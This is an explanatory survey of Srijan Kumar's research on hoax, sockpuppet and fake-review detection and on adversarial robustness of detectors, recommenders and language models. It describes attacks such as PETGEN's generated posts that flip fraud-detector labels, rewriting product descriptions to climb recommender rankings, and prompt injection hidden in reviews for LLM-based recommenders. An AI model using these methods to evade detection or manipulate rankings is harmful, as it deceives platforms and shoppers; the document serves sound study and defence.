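# Srijan Kumar's research on misinformation and on the adversarial robustness of recommender systems and language models

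## Finding and countering false claims and false accounts, 2014 to 2023

Srijan Kumar is a computer scientist who studies how people deceive one another online and how AI systems fail when someone manipulates their data. According to his Georgia Tech home page, he earned his PhD at the University of Maryland, then worked as a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford and a visiting researcher at Google AI before joining Georgia Tech. Georgia Tech's *Honoring Faculty Promotions, Spring 2026* (2026) lists him among the new associate professors with tenure, though his home page still gives his old title of assistant professor. He describes his field as "AI for Security and Security for AI". He started with AI for security, studying false articles, false accounts and false reviews.

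Misinformation here means false or misleading claims, whether or not the person spreading them knows they are false. Kumar's own work uses the word in different ways. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) kept it for honest mistakes and called deliberate falsehoods disinformation. His dissertation, *Characterization and Detection of Malicious Behavior on the Web* (Kumar, 2017), counted hoaxes and fraudulent reviews as misinformation too. The broad sense is more practical because bad medical advice does the same harm whatever its author believed. A malicious account is one that someone uses to deceive or harm, such as the account of a fake reviewer, a vandal or a banned user who has come back. A detector is a model that labels an account or a post as harmful or harmless.

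### False articles and false people

Wikipedia suits this kind of research because its editors record the falsehoods they catch. A hoax article is an entire article about something that does not exist, such as "Balboa Creole French", a language supposedly spoken on an island in California. Kumar and colleagues gathered 21,218 hoax articles from the English Wikipedia. In each case, a user created the article, a trusted volunteer checked it (Wikipedia calls this patrol), an editor flagged it as a hoax, and the community deleted it.

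Editors flagged 90% of hoaxes within an hour of patrol and 92% within a day, while about 1% lasted more than a year. A hoax that survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. Among hoaxes that lasted a week or more, the median drew three page views a day, though 24 hoaxes drew over 10,000 views each. These figures include only hoaxes that somebody eventually caught, so the true survival times are probably longer, by an amount that nobody can determine from this data.

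Most of the signs that an article was a hoax lay outside its text. Successful hoaxes, meaning those that passed patrol, lasted at least a month and drew at least five views a day, had a median length of 134 words, against 71 for legitimate articles, and about as many links to other Wikipedia articles. But the articles they linked to had fewer links among themselves, because it is hard to find a set of related articles that fits an invented subject. In 75% of cases, other Wikipedia articles had mentioned a legitimate article's subject more than a year before the article was created, compared with 35% for successful hoaxes. In 24% of cases, the first mention of a successful hoax's subject appeared less than an hour before the hoax did. Unregistered users, whom Wikipedia identifies only by internet address, wrote 45% of the first mentions for successful hoaxes, against 19% for legitimate articles.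 Kumar and colleagues suspect that many of these users were the hoaxers, who had logged out and were adding mentions to support their hoaxes. Accounts less than an hour old created 25% of successful hoaxes, compared with about 3% of legitimate articles.

The team used these features to train a random forest, a model that takes a vote among many decision trees. Given equal numbers of successful hoaxes and legitimate articles, it labelled 92% correctly. Its AUC was 0.98. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hoaxes are rare in real life, so the accuracy on an even split overstates how well the detector would work in practice. Suppose one new article in a hundred were a hoax and the detector mislabelled 8% of hoaxes and 8% of legitimate articles. Out of 10,000 articles, it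 would flag 92 of the 100 hoaxes, along with 792 legitimate articles. Volunteers could use such a detector to choose which articles to check, but it should not delete anything by itself. The team used it to find hoaxes that were still on the site, including an article about an alleged popcorn entrepreneur, "Steve Moertel", that had stood for almost seven years.

Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw 320 pairs of articles, one hoax and one genuine, and had to pick the hoax without searching the web. They were right 66% of the time. The detector scored 86% on the same pairs because it could use the edit histories of the articles' creators and the link network, while the raters had only the text. When the team restricted the detector to the article's appearance, it scored 47%, no better than guessing. This was expected, because the team had chosen genuine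 articles that resembled the hoaxes in length and layout. Still, on roughly equal terms, the raters did better than the detector, presumably because they understood what they were reading.

A sockpuppet is one of several accounts that the same person secretly runs. *An Army of Me* (Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017) uses a wider definition that counts any account whose owner has another one, secret or not. Its data cover all activity in nine discussion communities, including the comment sections of CNN, Fox News and Breitbart, with 2.9 million users and 62.7 million posts.

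Nobody had labelled the sockpuppets, so the team needed a rule for finding them. First they excluded the busiest 5% of internet addresses, which may belong to whole offices or countries, and the 5% of accounts that used the most addresses. Then they linked two accounts if both had posted from the same address, in the same discussion, within 15 minutes of each other, and had done so in at least three different discussions. This produced 3,656 sockpuppets in 1,623 groups, most of them pairs. The rule is deliberately strict and misses people who switch addresses, who are probably the more skilled deceivers.

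The two accounts in a pair wrote more like each other than like a comparable ordinary user, which suggests that puppetmasters don't usually keep one respectable account and one nasty one. Many of the differences between sockpuppets and ordinary users were tiny. For example, "I" made up 7.6% of sockpuppets' words and 7.4% of other people's. Communities' treatment of the two groups differed more. Moderators deleted 11% of sockpuppets' posts, compared with 8% for ordinary users, and readers reported them about twice as often.

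Not every sockpuppet was malicious. In 403 groups the accounts had nearly identical display names, so their owners were barely hiding the connection. Kumar and colleagues call the accounts in another 947 groups pretenders because their names clearly differed. Within shared discussions, 30% of sockpuppets supported their partner, 10% argued against it, and the rest stayed neutral. Some of the dissenters argued so weakly that the team suspected a straw man. Pretenders made up 74% of the supporters but only 58% of the dissenters, which makes sense if people use false names mainly to fake agreement.

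For a single account, the detector's AUC was 0.68, so it ranked a sockpuppet above a comparable ordinary user only about two times in three. For identifying which of two accounts was the partner of a known sockpuppet, its AUC was 0.91. The labels may have inflated that second figure. The team defined pairs as accounts that post in the same discussions at the same time, and one of the detector's inputs was the number of discussion threads two accounts shared, so the model was partly relearning the rule used to label the pairs. The 0.68 is a better guide to how well the detector would help a moderator judge an unfamiliar account.

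### Fake reviewers

Sockpuppets are profitable in online shops, where a seller can buy praise for a product or abuse for a rival's. A simple average of star ratings is easy to manipulate. An obvious fix is to give more weight to trustworthy reviewers, but identifying them requires knowing which products are good, which in turn depends on knowing which reviewers to trust. *REV2* (Kumar, Hooi and colleagues, 2018) addresses this circularity by estimating reviewers' trustworthiness and products' quality together.

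REV2 first rescales the stars, so that one star becomes −1 and five stars become +1. It then gives every user u a fairness F between 0 and 1, every product p a goodness G between −1 and 1, and every single rating a reliability R between 0 and 1. The core equations are:

F(u) = [sum of R(u,p) over all ratings that u gave] ÷ [number of those ratings]

G(p) = [sum of R(u,p) × score(u,p) over all ratings that p received] ÷ [number of those ratings]

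R(u,p) = [γ₁ × F(u) + γ₂ × (1 − |score(u,p) − G(p)| ÷ 2)] ÷ (γ₁ + γ₂)

A fair user is one whose ratings are reliable on average. A good product is one with high ratings, weighted by their reliability. A rating is reliable if it comes from a fair user and is close to the product's goodness, and the weights γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each condition matters. Each rating has its own reliability score, separate from the user's fairness, because honest people sometimes hold unusual opinions and fraudsters give some honest ratings as camouflage.

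In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Cal each give a kettle +1 and a lamp −1, while Dan gives the kettle −1 and the lamp +1. Both weights in the equations are 1, and every score starts at 1.

The algorithm updates goodness first. The kettle gets (1 + 1 + 1 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5, and the lamp gets −0.5. The algorithm then updates the reliability of each rating. Ana's rating of the kettle is 0.5 away from the kettle's goodness, so its reliability is ½ × (1 + 1 − 0.25) = 0.875. Dan's is 1.5 away, so its reliability is ½ × (1 + 1 − 0.75) = 0.625. Each user's rating of the lamp has the same reliability as their rating of the kettle. A user's fairness is the average reliability of their ratings, which is 0.875 for Ana, Ben and Cal, and 0.625 for Dan. The second round starts from these values, and Dan's fairness falls further because his lower fairness now reduces the reliability of his ratings.

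| Score | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodness of the kettle | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Goodness of the lamp | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Fairness of Ana, Ben and Cal | 1 | 0.875 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fairness of Dan | 1 | 0.625 | 0.44 | 0.25 |

Kumar and colleagues prove that the scores always converge. After t rounds, the error in fairness is at most (3/4)^t, and their formula gives a maximum of 53 rounds for a tolerance of one in a million. The running time grows only in proportion to the number of ratings, which matters for a shop with millions of ratings.

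The example also shows REV2's weak point. Its core measures agreement with the crowd, and a fraudster can buy a crowd. The three equations don't include any independent evidence that the kettle is good. If Dan opens four more accounts that copy his ratings, he has five votes to three, and the same arithmetic ends with a fairness of 0.625 for each of his accounts and 0.375 for each honest user.

Two additions make this harder. The first deals with newcomers by mixing the average fairness of all users into each user's score, as though everyone had already given a few average ratings. An account with two ratings therefore stays near the average and has limited influence in either direction. The second mixes in a measure of how normal the account's behaviour is, which REV2 takes from an earlier method called BIRDNEST. An account that posts ratings in rapid bursts, or at suspiciously regular intervals,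 gets a lower fairness score even if its ratings look sensible. On a network of Bitcoin traders who rate one another's honesty, the detector had an AUC of 0.71 with the core equations alone and 0.88 with everything included. But a patient fraudster can learn to post at a human pace, and Kumar's group later studied the attacker's side with PETGEN, an attack on detectors.

Across five datasets, REV2 beat or matched most of its rivals. Without any labelled examples, it came first in eight of ten comparisons and second in the other two. In the most persuasive test, the team sent the 150 users with the lowest fairness scores to fraud investigators at Flipkart, an Indian online marketplace. The investigators confirmed 127 of them as fraudulent, including all of the first 80. An earlier version of the method, described in *FairJudge* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2017), got 80 out of 100 right.

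These results come from REV2's six authors, two of whom worked at Flipkart, which explains how the test was possible. No outsider has confirmed the results or the system's use at Flipkart, though there is no particular reason to doubt either. The 2018 paper describes REV2 as "being deployed" there, and slides by co-author Subrahmanian in *Bots, Socks, and Vandals* describe it as "in production". About 85% of the worst-ranked accounts were fraudulent, but the check covered only the top 150 of 1.1 million users, so it cannot show how many fake reviewers ranked lower.

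### From finding to answering

A platform can delete a fake review once it detects it, but a false claim about a vaccine has usually reached people before anyone removes it, and somebody may need to answer it. During the pandemic, Kumar's group turned toward answering false claims. *The Role of the Crowd in Countering Misinformation* (2020), written with Nicholas Micallef, Bing He and others, is a case study of COVID-19. A 2022 study examined how sharing false claims about COVID-19 affects people's mental health. In 2023 He, Mustaque Ahamad and Kumar presented MisinfoCorrect, a program that writes replies to false claims about COVID-19 vaccines. The Web Conference, a leading computer science meeting, nominated the paper for its best paper award.

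MisinfoCorrect is trained by reinforcement learning. The program writes a reply, a scoring rule grades it, and training makes the kinds of reply that score well more likely. What the program learns therefore depends on the scoring rule. Software can grade the wording of many thousands of replies, but it cannot measure whether a reply changed what any reader believed.

This matters because of an old worry that corrections can backfire, leaving people more convinced of the falsehood than before. If that were common, a system that produced thousands of corrections would do harm on a large scale. Only an experiment on people can test this, and political scientists and a psychologist with no part in Kumar's work have now run a large one. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) first reported it in a preprint, *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*. It has since appeared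 in the journal *Royal Society Open Science*, according to Savat (2026) in *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds*.

The experiment tested prebunking, which means warning people about a false claim before they encounter it. In August 2024, 4,293 registered American voters were each randomly assigned one of five election rumours, such as hacked voting machines or dead people on the voter rolls. Half then read a short article, written by the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that described the rumour in weakened form and rebutted it with facts from a US government agency. The other half read an article about remote work. Everyone then read a persuasive piece, adapted from the news site Breitbart, that promoted their assigned rumour.

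Among those who had read about remote work, average belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 on a scale from 0 to 10. Among those who had read the warning, it fell from 4.85 to 4.78. The warning article therefore stopped the Breitbart piece from raising belief, but did not talk many people out of a rumour they already held. The effect was clearest for the rumour about voter rolls, where belief rose by 1.01 points without the warning and by 0.05 with it.

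Linegar and colleagues found no sign that the warning backfired. It lowered belief even among Republicans, where they would most expect backfire because Republicans believed the rumours most to begin with (about 7.3 out of 10, against 2.6 for Democrats). Articles generated from the finished prompt, with no further human editing, worked as well as the one that experts had reviewed. The team had not preregistered this comparison, and experts had put a good deal of work into the prompt, so the result does not show that the experts were unnecessary.

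When the researchers went back to the same voters later in August, the warning's effect on belief in the rumour was smaller but still there. At first, the warning had also reduced the drop in people's confidence in the accuracy of the national vote count, by about 0.19 points, but that effect was no longer statistically significant. The preprint is a better guide to these results than *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation*, a news story from Caltech, where the lead author did his PhD, which gives the impression that the effect on election confidence was the one that lasted.

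The trial is encouraging but indirect evidence for a system like MisinfoCorrect. It shows that text from a language model can protect people against a falsehood without strengthening the belief of those who already accept it. But participants read the warning in private, before the rumour, in a survey that asked them to read it. A reply on social media comes after the claim and publicly contradicts a particular person, so if corrections backfire at all, they are more likely to do so there.

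## Attacks on fraud detectors and recommender systems, 2019 to 2024

People who run malicious accounts change what they do when a platform catches them, so a detector updated only after that change is always late. Kumar (2023), in *Advances in AI for web integrity, equity, and well-being*, gives this as his reason for attacking the kind of model he had spent years building. If researchers can predict an adversary's next move, a platform can train its detector on that move in advance. If they predict the wrong attack, the training may not help the detector against the attack that actually occurs.

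A perturbation is a small change to a model's input or training data. An adversarial attack is a perturbation chosen to make the model give a wrong or altered output. Robustness is how little a model's output or accuracy changes under perturbation.

### Fooling a detector with one more post

*PETGEN* (He, Ahamad and Kumar, 2021) attacks detectors that process an account's posts in order and then label the account. The attacker can only add a new post, which the PETGEN program writes by imitating the account's style and recent subjects. Its training favours posts that flip the detector's label. In the white-box test, the attacker has full access to the detector, while in the black-box test, the attacker trains PETGEN against a substitute that imitates the detector's labels.

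One target was TIES, a model that Facebook uses to find malicious accounts. Kumar writes that manipulation can make TIES fail 26% of the time. The team ran the component of TIES that handles the order of events on data from 3,940 Yelp reviewers and 794 Wikipedia editors, about half of them malicious. They left out the component that uses connections between accounts because their data had none. The result is evidence of a weakness in the design, but the team did not test Facebook's live system, which has more signals to work with, so the result does not show how often a fraudster could fool it.

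The 2021 paper does not contain the 26% figure. It gives the share of correctly labelled accounts whose label flipped, separately for each dataset and level of access:

| Post added to the history (target: TIES) | Wikipedia, white-box | Yelp, white-box | Wikipedia, black-box | Yelp, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the user's own old posts | 16.3% | 11.5% | 15.0% | 12.0% |
| A post written by PETGEN | 24.0% | 35.8% | 33.0% | 19.7% |

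The two black-box results for PETGEN average 26.4%, which may be the source of the figure. The average across all settings and both detectors the team attacked is also about 26%.

A good part of the effect comes from adding any post, since repeating an old one flipped 12 to 16% of labels. On Wikipedia, a basic version of the generator that wasn't trained to fool detectors did about as well as the full program (26.5%). On Yelp it flipped only 11.7%, so the extra training clearly mattered there.

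The detectors were also weak before any attack. TIES had an F1 score of 0.62 on Wikipedia and 0.69 on Yelp. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged accounts that are malicious with the share of malicious accounts that are flagged. If F1 here refers to the malicious accounts, as it usually does, flagging every account would have scored about 0.67 on the Wikipedia data. An attack can easily flip labels that uncertain. The attack rate also counts honest accounts that PETGEN caused to be labelled as malicious, which doesn't help a fraudster escape detection.

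Kumar recommends the obvious defence, which is to add generated posts to the detector's training data. The PETGEN paper leaves defences to future work, so it provides no evidence that this would help.

### Birdwatch and banned users who return

Kumar made a similar argument about Birdwatch (now Community Notes), Twitter's programme in which users write notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes. Like REV2, Birdwatch had to cope with groups who agree to rate dishonestly. Kumar's Georgia Tech page describes his work with Rohit Mujumdar as the first investigation of how trustworthy Birdwatch was. Their 2021 paper, *HawkEye*, proposes a more robust reputation system. Birdwatch was then a pilot, so any weaknesses they found may not exist in Community Notes.

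Ban evasion is an example of real adversaries adapting. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, collected 8,551 cases from Wikipedia in which someone was banned, opened another account, and was banned again. The team started from groups of sockpuppets that Wikipedia's moderators had verified. Within each group, they looked for an account created after another's ban and kept only the first such pair.

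Users who later evaded a ban had been more committed from the start. Their first accounts lasted a median of 18 days and made 15 edits, compared with four hours and three edits for other banned accounts. Detectors built on such differences had an AUC of 0.78 for predicting who would come back and 0.85 for spotting a returning user soon after the new account appeared. For matching a new account to its banned predecessor, the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) was 0.97. MRR is the average score over all cases, where a case scores 1 if the right answer is ranked first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and so on.

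That last figure probably overstates how well the detector works. The data include only evaders whom moderators recognised, presumably by the same habits that the detector uses. Kumar notes that evaders fool moderators when they behave differently on the new account. By Reddit's own figures, which Niverthi and colleagues cite, its moderators identify only about 10% of evaders. In 2023 Kumar was working with the Wikimedia Foundation on a tool to help Wikipedia's moderators.

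### How a recommender learns from a sequence

A recommender system ranks items for each user from records of past behaviour. A sequential recommender also uses the order of that behaviour to predict what someone will want next. Kumar, Zhang and Leskovec built a sequential recommender called JODIE in *Predicting Dynamic Embedding Trajectory in Temporal Interaction Networks* (2019).

JODIE describes every user and every item by a list of numbers, called an embedding. Suppose a listener plays a song. JODIE updates the listener's embedding with this equation:

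u(t) = σ(W₁u(t⁻) + W₂i(t⁻) + W₃f + W₄Δ)

u(t⁻) and i(t⁻) are the embeddings of the listener and the song just before the play, f is any other information about the event, and Δ is the time since the listener last played anything. The W's are weights that JODIE learns in training, and σ is a function that keeps the results within a fixed range. A matching equation updates the song's embedding from the listener's.

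When the listener comes back, JODIE adjusts their embedding for the time that has passed, because tastes change. It then predicts the embedding of the next song and recommends the songs closest to that prediction. In tests on Reddit, Wikipedia, the music service LastFM and an online course, JODIE was at least 20% better than six other methods at predicting the next item. It was also 12% better on average at predicting when a user would be banned or a student would drop out, so the same method can also serve as a detector.

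The two equations also let one user indirectly affect another. When a listener plays a song, the song's embedding changes, which then changes the embedding of the next person who plays it.

### Changing one interaction

In *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations*, Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2022) examined how widely such effects can spread. They trained a recommender and saved its ranked lists. Then they deleted, inserted or replaced a single interaction in the training data, retrained the model from the same starting point, and compared the new lists with the old ones for every user.

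They used four datasets: 1.29 million LastFM song plays, about 193,000 Foursquare check-ins, 142,000 Wikipedia edits and 134,000 Reddit posts. The four models were JODIE, LatentCross (which YouTube has used), TiSASRec and an LSTM, a standard sequence model.

The team compared lists in two ways. Top-K Jaccard similarity takes the first K items of each list and divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items. For example, if a user's top five changes from ABCDE to AFBGH, the lists share two of eight distinct items, A and B, so the similarity is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. The order of the items within the top K doesn't affect the result. The experiments used K = 10.

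Rank-biased overlap (RBO) does take account of order. At each depth d, it counts the items that the first d places of both lists share, and divides by d:

| Depth | Old list | New list | Shared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | AB | AF | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | ABC | AFB | 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | ABCD | AFBG | 2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | ABCDE | AFBGH | 2 | 0.40 |

RBO is a weighted average of the last column, continued down the whole list:

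RBO = (1 − p) × [sum over all depths d of p^(d−1) × overlap at depth d]

With p = 0.9, the value Oh and colleagues recommend, each depth counts for 10% less than the one above it. The result is 0.64 over these five places alone, with the weights rescaled to add up to 1.

The team says that two randomly shuffled lists have an RBO score of about 0.5, but the formula gives about 0.01 with p = 0.9 and 1,000 items. Giving every depth equal weight would produce 0.5. The published RBO scores therefore probably measure agreement over the entire list, most of which no user ever sees, which would make Jaccard the better guide to changes at the top of the list.

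Even a random deletion changed the lists, with RBO mostly between 0.75 and 0.95. To find a more damaging change, the team designed CASPER, which builds a graph of the training data. Each interaction has an arrow to the same user's next interaction and another to the next interaction with the same item. CASPER picks the interaction from which the most later interactions can be reached by following the arrows. This is usually an early one, since an early change has more time to spread. The method needs the training data but not access to the model's parameters.

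These are the RBO scores on Foursquare, where lower means a bigger change:

| Model | Random deletion | CASPER deletion | CASPER replacement with the least popular item |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| TiSASRec | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| JODIE | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| LatentCross | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

For JODIE and LatentCross, replacing one well-chosen check-in changed the recommendation lists about as much as randomly shuffling them would. For the LSTM, the choice of interaction made little difference. This looks more like a training process that gives a different result after any small change than like the influence of one important data point.

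On LatentCross, the 20% of users with the least accurate recommendations kept fewer of their top ten items than the 20% with the most accurate, whichever perturbation method the team used. One likely reason is that the model gives items similar scores for these users, so a small change in the scores can reorder them.

Training normally involves random choices, such as the model's starting values. Oh and colleagues fixed all of them, so the two models would have been identical without the perturbation, and the altered interaction therefore caused the change. But they did not test what happens when the data stay the same and only the random choices vary. If that also produced an RBO of 0.78 for the LSTM, losing one check-in would be no worse than retraining the model with different random choices. Without that test, it is unknown how much of the instability is specific to changes in the data.

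A changed list is not necessarily a worse one. Accuracy barely moved after random deletions: the LSTM's MRR went from 0.8250 to 0.8241, and the other models changed even less. Lists can change without losing accuracy because training rewards a model for ranking the item the user actually chose next near the top, and leaves the order of everything else open. For the same reason, MRR does not measure whether the other nine recommendations were as good as the ones they replaced. Such changes hardly matter for songs, but the team worries about uses such as medicine, where a patient's recommended treatment could depend on a typing error in a stranger's record. They argue that a recommendation that changes so easily may not be worth following, which seems right, though none of their datasets is medical.

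CASPER changes recommendation lists without promoting any particular item, so the study does not show how adversaries can manipulate recommenders "to promote their content online", although Kumar later described it that way. It is better read as a stress test, also because the attack is hard to carry out from outside. The most effective changes are to old interactions, and an outsider can add clicks today but cannot delete someone else's from years ago.

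### Holding the rankings steady

Two years later, Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2024) proposed a defence in *FINEST*. Their method saves a trained recommender's lists as a reference, then trains it further while randomly deleting, replacing or inserting 1% of the interactions, with a fresh selection in every round. A penalty applies whenever the items at the top of a reference list change order, or when items from just below overtake them. The model is also still trained on its original task of predicting the next item, so that it does not lose accuracy as it becomes more stable.

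The team removed 0.1% of the training interactions, more than a thousand on LastFM, which was a harsher test than a single deletion. With random deletions, TiSASRec's top-ten Jaccard similarity was 0.28 without FINEST and 0.66 with it, so a typical user kept about eight of their ten recommendations instead of about four. Accuracy rose slightly, from an MRR of 0.154 to 0.164. The weakest result was for the LSTM on Foursquare with deletions selected using CASPER, where similarity rose from 0.11 to 0.22 and users still lost most of their top ten.

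Most of the benefit came from the penalty. In one comparison, using the model BERT4Rec on LastFM, RBO was 0.75 without FINEST and 0.83 with it. It was 0.81 when the team left out the simulated perturbations and 0.77 when they left out the penalty. So FINEST works mainly by keeping a model's rankings close to its earlier ones. If someone had manipulated the data before the reference model was trained, FINEST would preserve the manipulated rankings. Oh and colleagues point out that stability is also wrong for a new user with only a few interactions, whose recommendations ought to change when one of those interactions does.

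### Rewriting the product description

Many recommenders now use product descriptions, which help them rank new items that nobody has bought yet. Sellers write these descriptions themselves, so rewriting them is an easier way to try to move up the rankings than tampering with old clicks. Oh, Verma and Kumar (2024), in *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems*, tested what a dishonest seller could gain this way. The seller can change only the text of their own products. In the black-box version, the seller can see how products rank but has no access to the model's parameters or training data.

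The main method trains a small language model, meaning a model that learns from text to predict and generate text. The training rewards descriptions that read naturally and also score well with the recommender, or with an imitation of it in the black-box version. The team rewrote the descriptions of a random 1% of the books in an Amazon dataset. These are the black-box results with the stronger of two small language models:

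| Recommender | Average rank, original | Average rank, rewritten | Share of top-20 places, original | Share of top-20 places, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HybridMF | 543 | 385 | 10.9% | 55.2% |
| UniSRec | 552 | 457 | 8.8% | 14.7% |
| FDSA | 550 | 540 | 9.7% | 10.4% |
| AMR | 549 | 529 | 9.1% | 8.2% |

The share of top-20 places matters more than the average rank, since few shoppers scroll to number 385. By that measure, the attack was highly effective against HybridMF, modestly effective against UniSRec and almost ineffective against the other two. It also worked on HybridMF with other data, raising the rewritten products' share from 7% to 37% for Amazon electronics and from 11% to 19% for films.

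Before any rewriting, 1% of the books already filled about 10% of the top places, so the team probably ranked those books against only about a tenth of the catalogue. The absolute gains could be quite different in a shop that ranks its full catalogue.

The two recommenders that resisted suggest two defences. AMR was trained on perturbed text features, while FDSA relies mostly on each item's identity and little on its description. The drawback of the second approach is that a recommender that mostly ignores descriptions loses much of the benefit they offer for recommending new products.

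Five evaluators looked at 20 products each and chose the most realistic of three descriptions: the original, the rewritten one, and one by GPT-2, an older language model. They chose the rewritten one 32 times and GPT-2's nine times. If they made one choice per product, they chose the original 59 times, so people could often tell which it was. Some rewritten descriptions also contained invented facts. Oh and colleagues argue that an attacker who only wants a higher rank won't care, but a real seller might, because invented facts can lead to returns and complaints. A larger language model, given a few examples of the rewritten text, wrote more fluently but often described a different product.

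Since then, developers have begun to build recommenders around language models, which are also vulnerable to prompt injection. Someone hides instructions in text that the model will process, such as a review, and the model may follow them. In *RoLLMRec*, Shehmir and Kashef (2026) propose a defence that filters incoming text for such instructions, checks the model's answers against retrieved facts and gives less weight to untrustworthy sources. With 10% of prompts under attack, the right item still appeared in the top ten more than 63% of the time, and they report 15 to 25% higher resilience. They tested it on data from Yelp, MovieLens and Amazon Books, but not on images, though the design allows for them. The reported gain applies to the attacks they tried, and an attacker who had studied the filter and wrote text to evade it would be a harder test. Kumar had this kind of adversary in mind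 when he started attacking detectors.

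## Testing and protecting language models, 2022 to 2026

From 2022, Kumar's group tested language models by making small, realistic changes and measuring how far performance fell, much as it had tested detectors with PETGEN and recommenders in the rank list study. It later also built protections. Online publication lists mix Kumar's papers with those of other people who share his name, including a physicist. The group's papers on few-shot learning, images, health questions and protections all list him at Georgia Tech, while a benchmark paper from the consortium MLCommons lists him at the company Lighthouz AI.

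### Learning from a few examples

A developer can adapt a language model to a new task by training it on a few dozen examples written as fill-in-the-blank sentences. To sort film reviews, for instance, the developer adds "It was ___" to each review and trains the model to fill the gap with "great" or "terrible". This method is called prompt-based few-shot learning. *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding* (Nookala, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) compared it with full fine-tuning, which uses the whole labelled dataset.

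The researchers trained ALBERT, a model with 235 million parameters, on six tasks: judging sentiment, spotting duplicate questions, deciding whether a sentence answers a question, and three tests of whether one sentence follows from another. The few-shot versions were trained on 64 examples of each possible answer. The researchers measured accuracy on ordinary examples and on AdvGLUE, a public collection of examples altered with 14 attack methods and checked by people.

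| Training method | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, under attack | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 91.7% | 59.3% | 35.3% |
| Few examples, one prompt | 81.4% | 51.3% | 36.9% |
| Few examples, plus unlabelled text | 80.8% | 58.1% | 28.1% |
| Few examples, several prompts | 78.6% | 57.2% | 27.2% |
| Few examples, no prompt | 66.2% | 50.9% | 23.1% |

Nookala and colleagues conclude that basic prompting is less robust than full fine-tuning, but their evidence is weak. The relative falls in accuracy differ by less than two points, and prompting had the larger fall on only three of the six tasks, not four as they write. The accuracy under attack is more striking, because random guessing would average about 44% across these tasks, so a model at 51% has lost most of what it learned.

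Two remedies each raised accuracy under attack by six or seven points, though neither beat full fine-tuning. In one, the model labels extra text and then trains on those labels. In the other, developers train several models with differently worded prompts and combine their predictions. Both methods lose a smaller share of their accuracy under attack, partly because their accuracy is lower to begin with. The last row of the table has the smallest relative fall but also the lowest accuracy under attack, so relative fall is a poor guide for choosing a model.

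Accuracy under attack also improved with larger models and more data. With basic prompting, accuracy on attacked sentiment examples rose from 34% for a 12-million-parameter ALBERT to 54% for the largest version. Increasing the number of examples per answer from 16 to 256 raised it from 57% to 63%. All of these models are tiny by the standards of 2026, so the figures are of historical interest. The attacks were also prepared in advance, and someone who could probe a particular model might do more damage.

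### Adding words to pictures

In *Cross-Modal Attribute Insertions for Assessing the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Learning*, Ramshetty, Verma and Kumar (2023) tested whether adding true details to an image search lowers the rank of the right picture. For example, if someone changes a search for "girl on a chair" to "little girl on a wooden chair", a picture that matches both descriptions should rank at least as high as before.

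Their program detects the objects in a picture and attributes such as colour and material. It finds the same objects in the caption, and BERT, an older language model, suggests three words to put before each. The program inserts the word with the highest score:

score = p + 5s + 5d

Here p is the probability that BERT gives the word, s is the word's similarity to the detected attribute, and d is the distance between the new caption and the picture according to CLIP, a model that matches text with images. The program rescales each quantity so that its values for the three candidates add up to 1. The first two terms favour words that are natural and true, and the third favours words that make the caption a worse match for the picture according to CLIP.

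CLIP was also the search model tested, and its MRR fell from 0.632 to 0.536. For METER, a model that predicts whether a sentence follows from a picture, F1 fell from 0.791 to 0.625. Human raters scored the quality of the altered captions at 4.07 out of 5, against 4.12 for the originals, so the captions still made sense after the insertions.

Deleting random words lowered CLIP's MRR to 0.581, about half as large a fall. Because CLIP helped to choose the inserted words, the test measures something close to the worst case. Results would probably worsen less when people innocently add details to a search.

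An earlier study, *Robustness of Fusion-based Multimodal Classifiers to Cross-Modal Content Dilutions* (2022), added whole passages instead of single words. Kumar and his co-authors at Georgia Tech and Adobe trained two classifiers that combine a post's text and image. One sorted Twitter posts from disasters into five categories, such as damaged infrastructure or rescue work, and the other sorted Reddit posts into four, such as rage and happiness. A separate program picked keywords from each post's text and image and wrote new text around them. Its training rewarded text that misled the classifier.

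On the F1 scale, which runs from 0 to 1, a fall of 0.01 is one point.

| Text added to the post | F1, disaster posts | F1, Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.734 | 0.793 |
| A random web link | 0.705 | 0.773 |
| An ordinary automatic caption | 0.666 to 0.673 | 0.651 to 0.671 |
| Text written to mislead | 0.564 | 0.614 |

The misleading text lowered accuracy by 17 points on disaster posts and 18 on Reddit posts. The captions lowered it by between 6 and 14 points, which is arguably more worrying because nobody designed them to cause errors. A relief agency could lose that much accuracy just because people describe their photographs.

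Raters found the altered disaster posts nearly as believable as real ones (3.38 out of 5, against 3.61). But they were asked whether a post looked real, and a believable addition can still be false or change which category is correct, so some of the classifiers' "errors" may have been reasonable. The classifiers also combined separate text and image models that are now old, and how much performance drops may be quite different for current models.

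### Health questions in four languages

*Better to Ask in English* (Jin, Chandra and colleagues, 2023) varies the language of the question. The team took 2,070 health questions with expert answers, machine-translated them from English into Spanish, Chinese and Hindi, and put them to GPT-3.5, then a widely used OpenAI model. They measured correctness (how an answer compares with the expert's), consistency (how similar the answers are when someone asks the same question ten times) and verifiability (how well the model can tell a right answer from a wrong one).

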